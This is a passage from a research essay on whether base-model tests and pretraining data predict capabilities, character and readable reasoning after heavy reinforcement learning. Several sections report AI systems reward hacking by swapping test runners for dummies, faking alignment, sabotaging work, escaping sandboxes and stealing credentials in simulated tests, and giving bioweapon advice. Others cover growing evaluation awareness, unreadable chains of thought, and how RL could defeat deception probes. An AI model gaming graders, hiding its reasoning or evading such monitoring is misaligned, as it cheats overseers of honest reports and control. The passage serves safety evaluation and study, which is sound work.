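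Shen and colleagues describe correct moves below 5 per cent as nearly absent before RL, which overstates their rarity. A move just under that threshold would appear at least once in 16 attempts 56 per cent of the time. The comparison also starts from the fine-tuned model, not the base model. But a puzzle may need several moves this rare. If it needs three and the model finds each 5 per cent of the time, the model would complete the puzzle about once in 8,000 attempts, so a test with 1,000 attempts would probably record a failure.

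### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. In Shen's chess models, RL raised pass@1 but barely changed pass@16, so its apparent benefit depends on the metric. Which metric matters more for safety depends on the threat. An attacker who can check results and try again benefits from a high pass@k, while one who gets a single chance needs a high pass@1. But the choice of k can't explain the results of ProRL or Yuan's experiment, in which the trained model could reportedly do things the earlier one could not.

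Guessing probably explains little of the crossover, although it could raise scores at large k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would give a pass@1,024 of 64 per cent. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the base model solved in under 5 per cent of attempts. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and for 5 of 6 on AIME, leaving out one ambiguous case. The crossover also appeared in coding, where guessing has almost no chance of passing the tests.

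Contamination is harder to dismiss. If a base model saw benchmark problems during pretraining, it may occasionally recall a solution, which raises pass@k at large k and makes RL appear to add nothing. One of the coding benchmarks used problems from August 2024 to January 2025, which are less likely to be in the pretraining data, and the pattern persisted. Yuan's task was new by design, and Shen's team removed every pretraining game that passed through a puzzle position. Both studies report changes beyond simple sharpening, but they also used very different tasks, so contamination alone can't explain why their results differ from the benchmark results.

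Task difficulty seems to explain more. Most of Yue's mathematics models were trained on GSM8K and MATH, where a base model can often earn rewards by doing more reliably what it already does. Yuan's model learned to combine skills only when the training tasks required it, and Shen's models raised the probability of unlikely moves mainly on hard puzzles. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, likewise argue that treating supervised fine-tuning as imitation and RL as discovery is too coarse.

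Run length alone is a weaker explanation, because pass@256 got worse as Yue's run continued. A longer run probably adds abilities only if it keeps including tasks the model can't yet do reliably, as Cursor tries to do by replacing solved tasks. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained with more RL could eventually overtake the base model at large k. None of these experiments comes near parity at frontier scale.

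### Long tasks

Each of Yue's tests asks for a single answer or program. The researchers suggest that RL may need repeated interaction with an environment to go beyond the base model, and coding agents now get that kind of training. Base-model tests are also least informative for long, multi-step tasks, because the chance of completing the whole task is the product of the chances of completing each step.

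If a task has n steps, all of them must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability q, the model completes the task with probability qⁿ. Raising q from 0.90 to 0.99 has a very large effect when n is large:

| Steps | Success at 0.90 per step | Chance of any success in 1,000 attempts at 0.90 | Success at 0.99 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | Nearly 100% | 90% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 99.4% | 61% |
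| 100 | 0.003% | 2.6% | 37% |
| 200 | 0.00000007% | 0.00007% | 13% |

On a 50-step task, the base model almost always fails a single attempt, but 1,000 attempts would very probably reveal the ability. At 100 steps, 1,000 attempts would probably miss it, although the trained model, with the same improvement per step, succeeds more than a third of the time. At 200 steps, the base model succeeds about once in 1.4 billion attempts, so no realistic number of samples would reveal the ability.

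RL can produce this improvement without finding a rare success on the long task. It can train the model on ten-step tasks, which the model already completes 35 per cent of the time, and make each step more reliable. If the steps are similar, performance on the 200-step task improves even if training includes no rollouts of that length.

Real steps aren't independent, and an agent can notice a mistake and fix it. If the model learns to repair half its errors, its effective reliability per step rises from 0.90 to 0.95, and its success rate on the 50-step task rises from 0.5 per cent to about 8 per cent, even though it makes as many mistakes as before. Dependence between steps can also limit the gain. If a model always fails at the same point because it misunderstands the task, improving the other steps won't help much.

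The chess results are another reason not to assume that training on short tasks will always teach models to do long ones. After RL, Shen's models considered more alternatives at each point but did not look further ahead, and they still struggled with continuations of more than five moves. The comparison is only suggestive, because those were small models looking ahead without feedback, whereas a coding agent can run its program and see the error.

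### What a base-model test can still establish

A base model's success on a dangerous task is still strong evidence that a trained model could do it. If the base model succeeds once in a few hundred attempts, a developer should expect that RL could make it succeed reliably, unless later training works against that ability.

A test in which all k attempts fail suggests only that the success rate is below about 3/k with that prompt and those sampling settings. The settings matter because many tests exclude the least likely tokens. Yue and colleagues, for example, sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95 per cent of the probability at each step. An output that needs a token outside that set cannot appear in such a test, but it could appear in an RL run that samples from the full distribution.

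For a long task, testing the steps separately is more informative than repeating the whole task. Suppose a task has 50 steps, and a model succeeds at each of 49 steps 99 per cent of the time but at the remaining step only once in a million attempts. It completes the whole task about once in 1.6 million attempts, and perfecting the other 49 steps would only raise this to once in a million. A step the model almost never completes is therefore a much better reason to expect continued failure than a low score on the whole task.

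Prompting alone isn't enough to show that a model is missing a step. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes prompting from fine-tuning a model to perform the dangerous task. Fine-tuning can reveal an ability that prompts miss, sometimes with very little training. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 per cent. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits of information from a single example can often unlock much of a model's best performance when the ability is already there. If a small amount of fine-tuning makes a step reliable, the ability was probably latent. If it doesn't, RL would have to teach the step, as training seems to have done for the small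 models that learned difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

Measurements before RL can also help forecast what RL will achieve. In Shen's chess models, pretraining loss predicted the score after heavy RL more accurately than it predicted the score before RL. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* also found early predictors in Qwen2.5 7B, which is weak at chess. Several measurements taken after supervised fine-tuning, including how often the model hallucinated, predicted its performance after RL. The best version after RL surpassed leading open reasoning models at chess. Such forecasts need results from similar models that have already been through RL, and a developer may not have those results for a new kind of dangerous task.

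Whether a model gains a skill that its base model lacks depends on how much training follows. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that even fine-tuning the whole model fails to add certain missing skills unless it lasts about as long as pretraining. That is reassuring for a short RL run, but in the parity example the model trains on 11 trillion rollout tokens after 15 trillion tokens of pretraining. RL may need even longer than fine-tuning on text to teach such a skill, because it supplies much less information per token. Still, at parity a developer can no longer rely on post-training being too short to teach it.

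## Whether character, values and readable reasoning survive reinforcement learning

Knowing everything a model can do is not enough to predict which abilities it will use, or for what purpose. Researchers who try to predict this from the base model usually assume that a chatbot is one of the characters its base model learned to play. RL might leave that character unchanged, alter it, or give the model goals that don't belong to any character.

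### The assistant as a character

In the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, these characters come from pretraining. A network learns to simulate the people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text, because predicting what they write requires some model of what they believe and want. Post-training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and users of the chatbot mostly interact with it.

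This gives a rule for predicting what training will do. Take a prompt x and a response y that the developer trains on, and ask what sort of character would write y in reply to x. Training makes the Assistant more like that character. In its strictest form, the rule is Bayes's theorem:

P(character | x, y) ∝ P(character) × P(y | x, character)

The result for KL-penalised RL had the same form, but there the reward was evidence about outputs. Marks and colleagues think the strict version is too strong, partly because of the coin-flip experiment described earlier.

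The best-known case is emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to put security flaws into code that users had requested in good faith. In unrelated conversations, the models then expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. An invented example illustrates how this could happen. The Assistant starts as a competent helper with probability 98 per cent, a careless programmer with 1.9 per cent and a malicious one with 0.1 per cent. The helper inserts an unrequested flaw 0.1 per cent of the time, the careless programmer 5 per cent and the malicious one 50 per cent. After two training examples with flaws, the probabilities are 0.3 per cent for the helper, 16 per cent for the careless programmer and 84 per cent for the malicious one.

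If the careless programmer inserts flaws 20 per cent of the time instead of 5, the probability of the malicious character rises to only 25 per cent. It rises either way, but nobody has measured the numbers that determine by how much. A critic could fairly object that if emergent misalignment had never appeared, the same theory would have explained its absence too, because most bad code comes from careless people. Predictions made before an experiment would be better evidence for the theory.

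The theory does explain inoculation prompting. If the user explicitly asks for insecure code, all three characters will write it, so the code is no evidence of which one the Assistant is. Models trained on the same code with such a request did not become broadly misaligned.

Wang and colleagues (2025) studied versions of GPT-4o that had become misaligned in this way and found one SAE feature they could use to amplify or suppress the bad behaviour. The feature was also active on pretraining documents that quoted morally questionable characters. Chen and colleagues (2025) found directions in models' activations, which they call persona vectors, for traits such as evil and sycophancy. Training data and prompt instructions both move a model along these directions, so training seems to use some of the same internal mechanisms as a request to play a part.

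Lu and colleagues (2025) found an "Assistant axis" in the activations of chat models, with helpful professionals close to the Assistant's end. Pushing a model's activations toward the other end made it stop identifying itself as an AI assistant. The axis also exists in the corresponding base models, where it seems to represent assistant-like human characters. This is good evidence that the Assistant starts out as a selection from what the base model already represents. But Marks and colleagues do not report how any of these measurements change over a long RL run.

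### Two reasons to expect persistence

Marks and colleagues' first reason is the elicitation theory. The less a model learns in post-training, the more of its behaviour must come from the base model's characters.

Their second reason would apply even if post-training taught a lot. A network that can simulate many people pursuing many goals can already act purposefully in flexible ways. Post-training mostly requires conversations that a knowledgeable, helpful person could have, so adapting an existing character is an easy way to score well. Training also tends to modify existing mechanisms, much as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. The argument is only that a language model has this easier option, since RL can also produce purposeful behaviour without a character, as it has in networks that started from random weights and learned to play chess and Go at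 a superhuman level.

Marks and colleagues expect the first reason to weaken as post-training grows, because more training gives a model more chances to learn goals from scratch. They are less sure about the second, which depends more on the kind of task. Characters might be of little use to a model that reads industrial sensors or runs hundreds of factories at once. But new pretraining text describes earlier chatbots, which may give later models a richer assistant character to build on. Their impression that the theory held up during 2025 is some evidence for it, but they don't report what share of training was RL for the models behind that impression.

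RL might also affect how the network chooses between characters. Suppose a base model can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob when asked about them. In the second case, the system deceives its users even though neither character is lying. Marks and colleagues call the mechanism that chooses the character a router. If RL trained a router to choose characters that keep users engaged, the model could pursue a goal that none of its characters had.

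### Preferences outside the assistant's turn

In the coin-flip experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured a task it liked, but its base model did not. The experiment tested the user's side of a conversation, which post-training hardly trains a model to write. Marks and colleagues built the fifty variants from five liked and five disliked tasks, and swapped which kind came with heads.

Sonnet 4.5 also avoids some harmful content when there is no conversation. Given the start of a document that claims to explain how to make anthrax, it always changes the subject. But post-trained models often still behave like base models outside a conversation. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats, without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file.

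The coin-flip result therefore shows a disposition that the base model lacked under the same prompt. It doesn't show whether the network as a whole has acquired preferences or the Assistant's preferences are influencing text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. A useful control would show the base model several conversations in which an assistant expresses the same likes and dislikes, then repeat the coin flip. If the base model also began to favour the liked task, selecting a character would be enough to explain the result.

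### Changing the characters in the training text

If the Assistant comes from pretraining, different pretraining text should produce a different Assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each on about 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. One model trained on ordinary text and another on text from which a filter had removed most discussion of AI. The other two trained on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent synthetic documents, including news stories, research papers and fiction. In high-stakes situations, the AI systems in one model's synthetic documents behaved badly and those in the other's behaved well.

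The test had 4,174 questions with two possible answers. One question asks the model to design its successor and offers a choice between following the developer's specification and secretly preserving its own values. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, and the researchers held back the rest. The base models chose the misaligned answer this often:

| Training text | Situations covered by the documents | Held-back questions |
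|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would give 50 per cent, so the 45 and 51 per cent scores are weak evidence of bad character. In the last row, a small amount of text about well-behaved AI produced a strong preference that carried over to questions the documents did not cover.

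All four models then had the same post-training, with supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 pairs of answers. The model trained on good examples kept most of its advantage. With a system prompt telling the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, it chose the misaligned answer 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. The documents also worked well when the researchers added them only in an extra stage at the end of base training, which suggests a developer could change a model's character without repeating pretraining.

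One base-model finding did not hold after post-training. The model trained on stories of badly behaved AI scored worst before post-training, but afterwards it scored better than the model trained on ordinary text. The best-scoring base model was still the best. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model which has learned to represent bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it.

The experiment supports the idea that post-training selects an existing persona, but it provides little evidence about heavy RL. Supervised fine-tuning used about 4 billion tokens, 0.7 per cent of the number used in base training, and the researchers did not try RL with automatically checked answers. By the earlier formula, RL on a model of this kind would need about 410 billion rollout tokens to reach parity. Tice and colleagues also found that good examples in pretraining did not protect a model against emergent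 misalignment, so even a strong starting character may not withstand narrow training on bad behaviour.

### What models learn from reward hacking

RL can produce that kind of bad training data without anyone writing it. If a grader has a loophole, the model's own attempts at cheating earn high scores, and training reinforces them.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025) examined what else a model learns when it learns to cheat during RL. The researchers used prompts or synthetic documents to tell a model about loopholes, then trained it with RL in coding environments from Anthropic's own production training. Models that learned to cheat also pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious users and committed sabotage in unrelated tests. Preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training and inoculation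 prompting each helped. The success of inoculation prompting supports persona selection, because the prompt changes what cheating implies about the character that does it.

The effect has been hard to reproduce. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models from two families, Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS. The models often learned to cheat, but they did not consistently become broadly misaligned. One of the worst runs scored 12.8 per cent across six tests, and nearly all of that came from a test in which the model framed a colleague 65 per cent of the time (about 10.8 of the 12.8 points, if the overall score is a simple average).

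Golechha and colleagues also found that the synthetic documents alone made two of the four models more misaligned before RL began, an effect Anthropic had not seen. In preliminary experiments, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training on documents that only discuss Claude's tendency to cheat, without showing any cheating, could raise or lower how often a model cheated (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). Some of what looks like an effect of RL may therefore come from training on such documents.

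*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, by Yudelson and Ivanov, trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b without the documents, in a varied set of coding environments where the models had to find the loopholes themselves. GPT-OSS learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also cheated more in new environments, but their results on Anthropic's six misalignment tests were essentially unchanged. They didn't become broadly misaligned even when the prompt described cheating as evil and training rewarded it anyway. Supervised fine-tuning on bad examples did make both models misaligned.

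Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a set of tricks rather than a new character or a general desire for reward. The models often tried one exploit in an unfamiliar environment and then stopped, whereas a model with a general desire for reward would have tried others. They suspect that synthetic documents may teach a model that reward hacking is a single trait that goes with a malicious character. This would help explain why Anthropic's result was much stronger, but the reason may instead be that Yudelson and Ivanov's RL was too short or badly tuned.

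*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment at Anthropic, in which researchers put a model the size of Claude Opus through large-scale RL in 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulated security tests, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked another organisation's systems to get an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. It also gave advice on making biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. The checkpoint from before this RL never made an unauthorised attack.

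The model seemed aligned when there was no clear grader or no misaligned action that would earn a high score. Qi and colleagues found no sign of self-preservation, sabotage of research or attempts to gain reward beyond the current task. A generally malicious character should have been visible in some of those tests, so the pattern looks more like a new disposition to pursue the score. Training could still have selected a persona learned in pretraining, because pretraining text now includes many descriptions of AI systems that cheat their graders. Comparing the model with its starting checkpoint shows that this training caused the attacks, but not which explanation is right.

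Composer 2.5 is weaker evidence about character. Cursor reports that the model, when asked to rebuild a deleted feature, found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover a function's signature. In another task, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing library. Both are resourceful ways of avoiding the intended work, and a human programmer might do the same. These examples show new strategies, but the model's wider dispositions remain unknown because Cursor does not compare this behaviour with that of Kimi K2.5 or test the model outside coding.

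### Sensitivity to graders and tests

A more direct way to look for new goals is to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour follows. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, did this at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on synthetic documents. In one copy's documents, graders reward one style of code, f, while OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style. The other copy's documents reverse this. The measure is then

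grader gap = P(f | grader rewards f) − P(f | grader rewards the opposite)

If the first copy uses the style 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap is 50 points. The gap is zero if the model ignores both authorities, and negative if it follows the leadership. As a check, the researchers tested a version of GPT-OSS 120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. For one coding style, its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

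They then measured checkpoints from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 that targeted capability and included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow between the early and late checkpoints. When the documents instead set users, developers and a fictional EU law against each other, the gaps stayed small. In tests where a model could finish a task only by breaking a promise or falsifying a log, the late checkpoint's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early checkpoint's did.

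Of these experiments, this one gives the clearest evidence of a new disposition. If RL had simply selected a more obedient character, the model should also have become more responsive to its users and developers. The measurements come from a single run, so they separate the effects of RL from those of earlier training. However, they don't include the base model, and a character who cares only about passing exams would produce the same pattern.

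Models may also become more aware of being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent over one RL run. RL may increase the use of an existing concept without creating a new character or goal, since base models are trained on text about AI tests and RL gives them practice at working out what a task requires. The growth of features for suspicious and fictional content during Sonnet 4.5's training fits this explanation.

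The change affects the measurement of every other disposition. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the scenarios it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If the share it recognises as tests rises from 2 to 20.6 per cent, measured misconduct falls from 9.8 to 7.9 per cent, even though the model's character stays the same.

### Readable reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They can do this in ordinary language because pretraining taught them how people explain their steps. RL starts from a model that already reasons this way and reinforces the attempts that succeed. The readability of the reasoning therefore comes from the base model, much as character does.

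If a grader checks only the final answer, the reward does not directly favour readable reasoning. In an invented example, a model reasons in plain English 99.9 per cent of the time and in a private shorthand 0.1 per cent of the time, and the shorthand earns an average reward 0.1 higher. With a KL penalty coefficient β of 0.1, the optimal policy uses the shorthand only 0.27 per cent of the time. With β at 0.01, it does so 96 per cent of the time, and with no penalty there is no limit on the increase. In practice, a whole rollout in shorthand would at first be far rarer than 0.1 per cent, so any real change would probably be gradual.

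Marks and colleagues are unsure whether their theory predicts that a model's chain of thought will remain readable. If the model treats its chain of thought as the Assistant's thinking, the text should remain readable, because such a character would think in readable language. If the model treats it only as a calculation that helps produce the Assistant's answer, the theory gives no reason to expect readable text.

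The results so far are mixed. After large-scale RL, Qi's model still openly expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader. In Yudelson and Ivanov's experiment, GPT-OSS often wrote that it was going to cheat, while Kimi cheated without writing that it would. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down. Readable reasoning can therefore still leave out what determined the answer.

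A KL penalty, which is meant to keep a model close to its starting point, can make the model's reasoning a worse guide to its behaviour. Golechha and colleagues found that Olmo 32B more often wrote out an honest attempt at a problem and then submitted a cheat when the penalty was higher. This is possibly because the reasoning contains most of the tokens, so the model can earn the reward with the least penalty by leaving the reasoning as it was and changing only the answer. The text would then still resemble the starting model's even though the behaviour had changed.

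If a new model's reasoning is a poorer guide to its actions than its predecessor's, RL may not be the cause, because the two models may also differ in their base model and mid-training. Comparing checkpoints from a single RL run would separate the effect of RL from those differences.

### Two forecasts for goals under heavy RL

*AI 2027* (2025), a forecast written as a story by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, starts from a view much like persona selection. Its fictional base model can imitate any author, and early post-training fixes it in the role of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Heavy training on long tasks then gradually distorts that role, loosening the model's standard of honesty to allow convenient phrasing and teaching it that lying is acceptable when the task requires it.

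Useful subgoals also become goals in themselves. At first the model gathers information and resources to help people. Reasoning through that justification every time takes computation and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually removes the reasoning and leaves the habit. A later model, trained much more intensively, ends up with drives such as writing working code and gaining knowledge and power. Its individual copies have no drive to preserve themselves, because shutting them down is a routine part of the work.

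RL could reuse the mechanisms behind the Assistant character and still produce goals that no character in the pretraining text has. Similarly, a bat's wing is an adapted forelimb, but someone who had studied only the ancestral limb would not have predicted flight. The disagreement is over whether a heavily trained model's goals will continue to resemble those of a recognisable character or will come to depend mainly on what the training rewarded.

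One test would be to take two base models like those of Tice and colleagues, which differ only in their training data about AI, and give both the same RL up to parity. If they still behaved differently in situations with no grader, the characters from pretraining would have survived. If they became alike, that alone would not prove *AI 2027* right, because under Bayes's theorem enough evidence overrides any starting preference. For example, one character's initial advantage of ten to one disappears after about 24 independent examples that each favour a rival character by only 1.1 to 1.

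Researchers could tell the forecasts apart by checking which traits appear together. When training selects a persona for one trait, the persona's other traits come with it, as in emergent misalignment, where training on bad code also produced hostility to people. If RL rewards gathering resources and selects an ambitious, human-like character, that character should also tend to resist being shut down, even though training never rewarded that. Ambition could grow without any concern for survival if RL instead builds goals directly from rewards.

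Qi's model is closer to the second pattern, since it sought reward aggressively and showed no self-preservation. It did not pursue reward beyond the current task, so its behavior falls well short of the lasting goals in *AI 2027*. Earlier safety training could also have suppressed self-preservation while leaving the more heavily rewarded cheating in place. A clean test would run the same RL on a base model without the safety training and check the unrewarded traits at several points during the run.

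## Safety cases that rest on the base model

Developers have to decide whether to release a model long before anyone has settled questions like these. Their safety case can rest partly on studies of the base model or its training text.

### The parts of a safety case

The main claim of a safety case can be quite exact. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives the example that the probability of catastrophe will stay below 0.1 per cent during a set period. Narrower claims supporting it might be that nobody will steal the weights and that the model can't help anyone build a biological weapon.

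*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a common layout for safety cases, made up of claims, arguments and evidence. Suppose the claim is that a model can't help a novice grow a dangerous virus. The evidence might be that it failed a set of virology questions, and the argument might be that a model able to help would have answered some of them. The case also rests on assumptions, such as that the developer tested the weights it will release. If the evidence comes from the base model, that assumption is false, and the developer has to replace it with a claim that the result transfers to the released model.

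An extra claim can lower confidence a lot. If a case needs five independent claims and each is 99 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is 95 per cent. Adding a transfer claim that is 80 per cent likely lowers this to 76 per cent. Clymer and colleagues' framework lets developers attach probabilities to claims and combine them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies a fuller method, Assurance 2.0, to the cyberattack template described earlier.

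Clymer and colleagues sort safety arguments into four kinds. In their illustration, a diamond may be safe from a robber because he is an infant (inability), is in jail (control), or doesn't steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of the security firm vouches for its safety (deference). They expect developers to rely on these in roughly that order as AI systems become more capable. Feakins and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built its own templates and sketches directly on this work.

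An inability argument starts with a team of testers who list the ways a model could cause harm and design safe tasks to stand in for them. The model must fail these tasks even after fine-tuning that reliably brings out its abilities. The testers must also be about as inventive as real attackers. Finally, the model must stay unable to do the tasks as it learns or as people modify it. Clymer and colleagues wrote this last premise to cover changes after deployment, such as a model learning from hundreds of conversations with biology professors. When the evidence comes from a base model, the premise must also cover all of post-training.

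### Inability through missing knowledge

One way to make a model unable to help with a weapon is to keep the relevant knowledge out of its pretraining data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most frontier developers already do some basic filtering for safety. A safety case based on it needs these premises:

1. The filter removed nearly all the text that teaches the dangerous material.
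2. A model trained on the remaining text doesn't know that material.
3. Later training doesn't supply it.
4. The model can't get it from somewhere else while in use.
5. A model without it gives an attacker no meaningful help.

The best evidence for the first three comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, some with filtered data and some without. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of biology keywords, 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents. For the last 50 billion tokens, a milder version passed the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless, which roughly halved the number removed at that stage. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the training compute, and the researchers saw no loss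 of unrelated abilities.

To measure the models' knowledge, the researchers used questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Simple tricks can raise scores on multiple-choice tests like this. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the original question set, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they didn't show the options and compared the probability the model assigned to each answer. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test.

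The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered topics. The filtered models resisted this better than models with any other single safeguard they tried. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text.

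The Wikipedia result suggests that RL on unrelated tasks would not bring the knowledge back, but the attack used only about 0.06 per cent as many tokens as pretraining. Parity on a model of this size would take 410 billion rollout tokens, as calculated earlier, which is about 1,350 times as many as the attack used.

That comparison overstates the threat from RL, because the attack text taught the missing subject directly. An RL rollout contains only what the model can already write and what the environment returns. Without search tools, the main source of new facts is the grader. Suppose a laboratory procedure depends on ten choices, each with 20 equally plausible options. There are about 10 trillion combinations, so a grader that scores only the whole procedure would almost never reward a guess. If the grader gives credit for each correct choice, 60 random attempts would have a 95 per cent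 chance of finding the right option for any given choice. RL without search tools could therefore restore the knowledge, but probably only if the developer built a grader that already contained it.

The fourth premise fails when a model has search tools. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question, and the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking made them worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, likewise concludes that online retrieval limits what safeguards applied during training can guarantee.

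O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could also find any information a model can find by searching, so the model may add little. This seems right for looking up a fact, and their questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract. But RL with search tools trains a model to run many searches, discard bad sources and combine the rest into a plan, which many people could not do with the same search engine. The filter has no effect on that skill, and the more RL the model gets, the more help it could give with a subject missing from its training data.

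Search results can also get into the weights of later models when developers reuse saved rollouts as mid-training text. If developers filter only the original web text, a document they removed from pretraining could re-enter the training data in a saved search result. They can avoid this by running the same filter over the rollouts.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, ran an experiment at OpenAI that is close to what such a case needs. They used RL with web browsing to make GPT-OSS as capable as possible on tasks related to creating biological threats. The trained model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below the company's "High" risk level. This is useful evidence about the model after RL and with tools. But the experiment compared it with other models, not with versions of GPT-OSS trained on differently filtered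 text, so it doesn't show how much filtering would help.

If a model has no search access, the argument can hold after heavy RL as long as the developer limits what the tasks and graders contain. Limiting that content matters more than limiting compute. If the model has open web access, the argument fails as an inability argument, but a developer can turn it into a control argument by restricting what the model can retrieve. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could give only trusted users access to databases of sensitive biology. This works only while the provider keeps the weights secure, so it won't work for a model that anyone can download.

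Filtering may not work for dispositions even where it works for knowledge. Other researchers found that models trained on data filtered for toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for scientific knowledge because a scientific fact is precise and appears in few documents, whereas a model can be rude or compliant without knowing any particular fact. Tice and colleagues found that discussion of AI in pretraining text contributes to misalignment, so some filtering may still help with dispositions.

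### Probes built from human deception

If the concern is that a model will deceive people, a safety case can rely on detecting the deception. Marks and colleagues give three reasons to expect that auditors will be able to do this from a model's activations. Each depends on a condition that RL could undermine:

| Reason for optimism | Condition | How RL could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous behaviour will come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment | The behaviour comes from a persona | Training creates a habit or goal that no persona has |
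| The model represents its own deception much as it represents deceptive people in pretraining text | The old representation is still in use | The direction changes, or training adds another one |
| The trait is active in the network while the model misbehaves | The model represents what it is doing as deceptive | Misleading answers become routine |

These reasons mainly support what Marks and colleagues call top-down methods, in which auditors choose a list of traits and build a probe for each. The familiar traits matter because auditors use them to decide what to list. A probe for resentment won't help auditors detect a model that falsifies a log because graders have rewarded error-free logs.

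Marks and colleagues address whether old representations stay in use by citing Minder's finding that under 1 per cent of features were specific to the post-trained model. This small share offers limited reassurance because, according to Marks and colleagues, the new features in such studies often concern refusal, responses to false information and questions about the model's emotions. An auditor looking for deception would especially want to know about the first two. Minder's comparison also involved chat training, not RL that uses about as much compute as pretraining.

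The condition that the model represents its behaviour as deceptive may be the weakest. Marks and colleagues' evidence that traits are active at run time comes from models that narrow training had made broadly misaligned. An active "villain" feature is most likely in such models because their whole character had changed. By contrast, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes most everyday misbehaviour to poor RL incentives on tasks that are hard to check. It suggests that the behaviour may come from something like subconscious drives together with motivated reasoning, not from a goal the model is actively pursuing. If a grader has rewarded reports that claim success, a model could learn to claim success without representing the claim as a lie, and a deception probe would then have nothing to detect.

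A probe could also fail when the model switches characters, as in the earlier example of Alice and Bob. Neither character lies, so a probe trained on human liars would probably not flag the switch. Retraining the probe on the final model wouldn't help unless the new examples included this kind of switch.

When the model represents its deception as deception, evidence from the final model can repair the argument. Auditors could collect cases where the model's statement contradicts a record of what it did or something it reliably states in other conversations, then run the probe on them without adjusting it. If the probe caught all 300 of 300 cases, they could be 95 per cent confident that it misses no more than about 1 per cent of similar cases. A limit on RL compute can't replace this test, because nobody knows how much RL makes a probe unreliable. If the model doesn't represent the deception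 at all, the argument fails, and auditors have to compare the model's claims with the records directly.

### The conditioned predictor

The auditing argument needs only some concepts to survive RL. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Evan Hubinger and coauthors, considers the stronger possibility that the whole model is still a predictor. The paper compares pretraining to predicting what a set of cameras will record. For a language model, the cameras are the process that turns events in the world into web pages and then into training text. A prompt is part of the recording, and the model infers from it what kind of world would contain that text, then predicts the rest.

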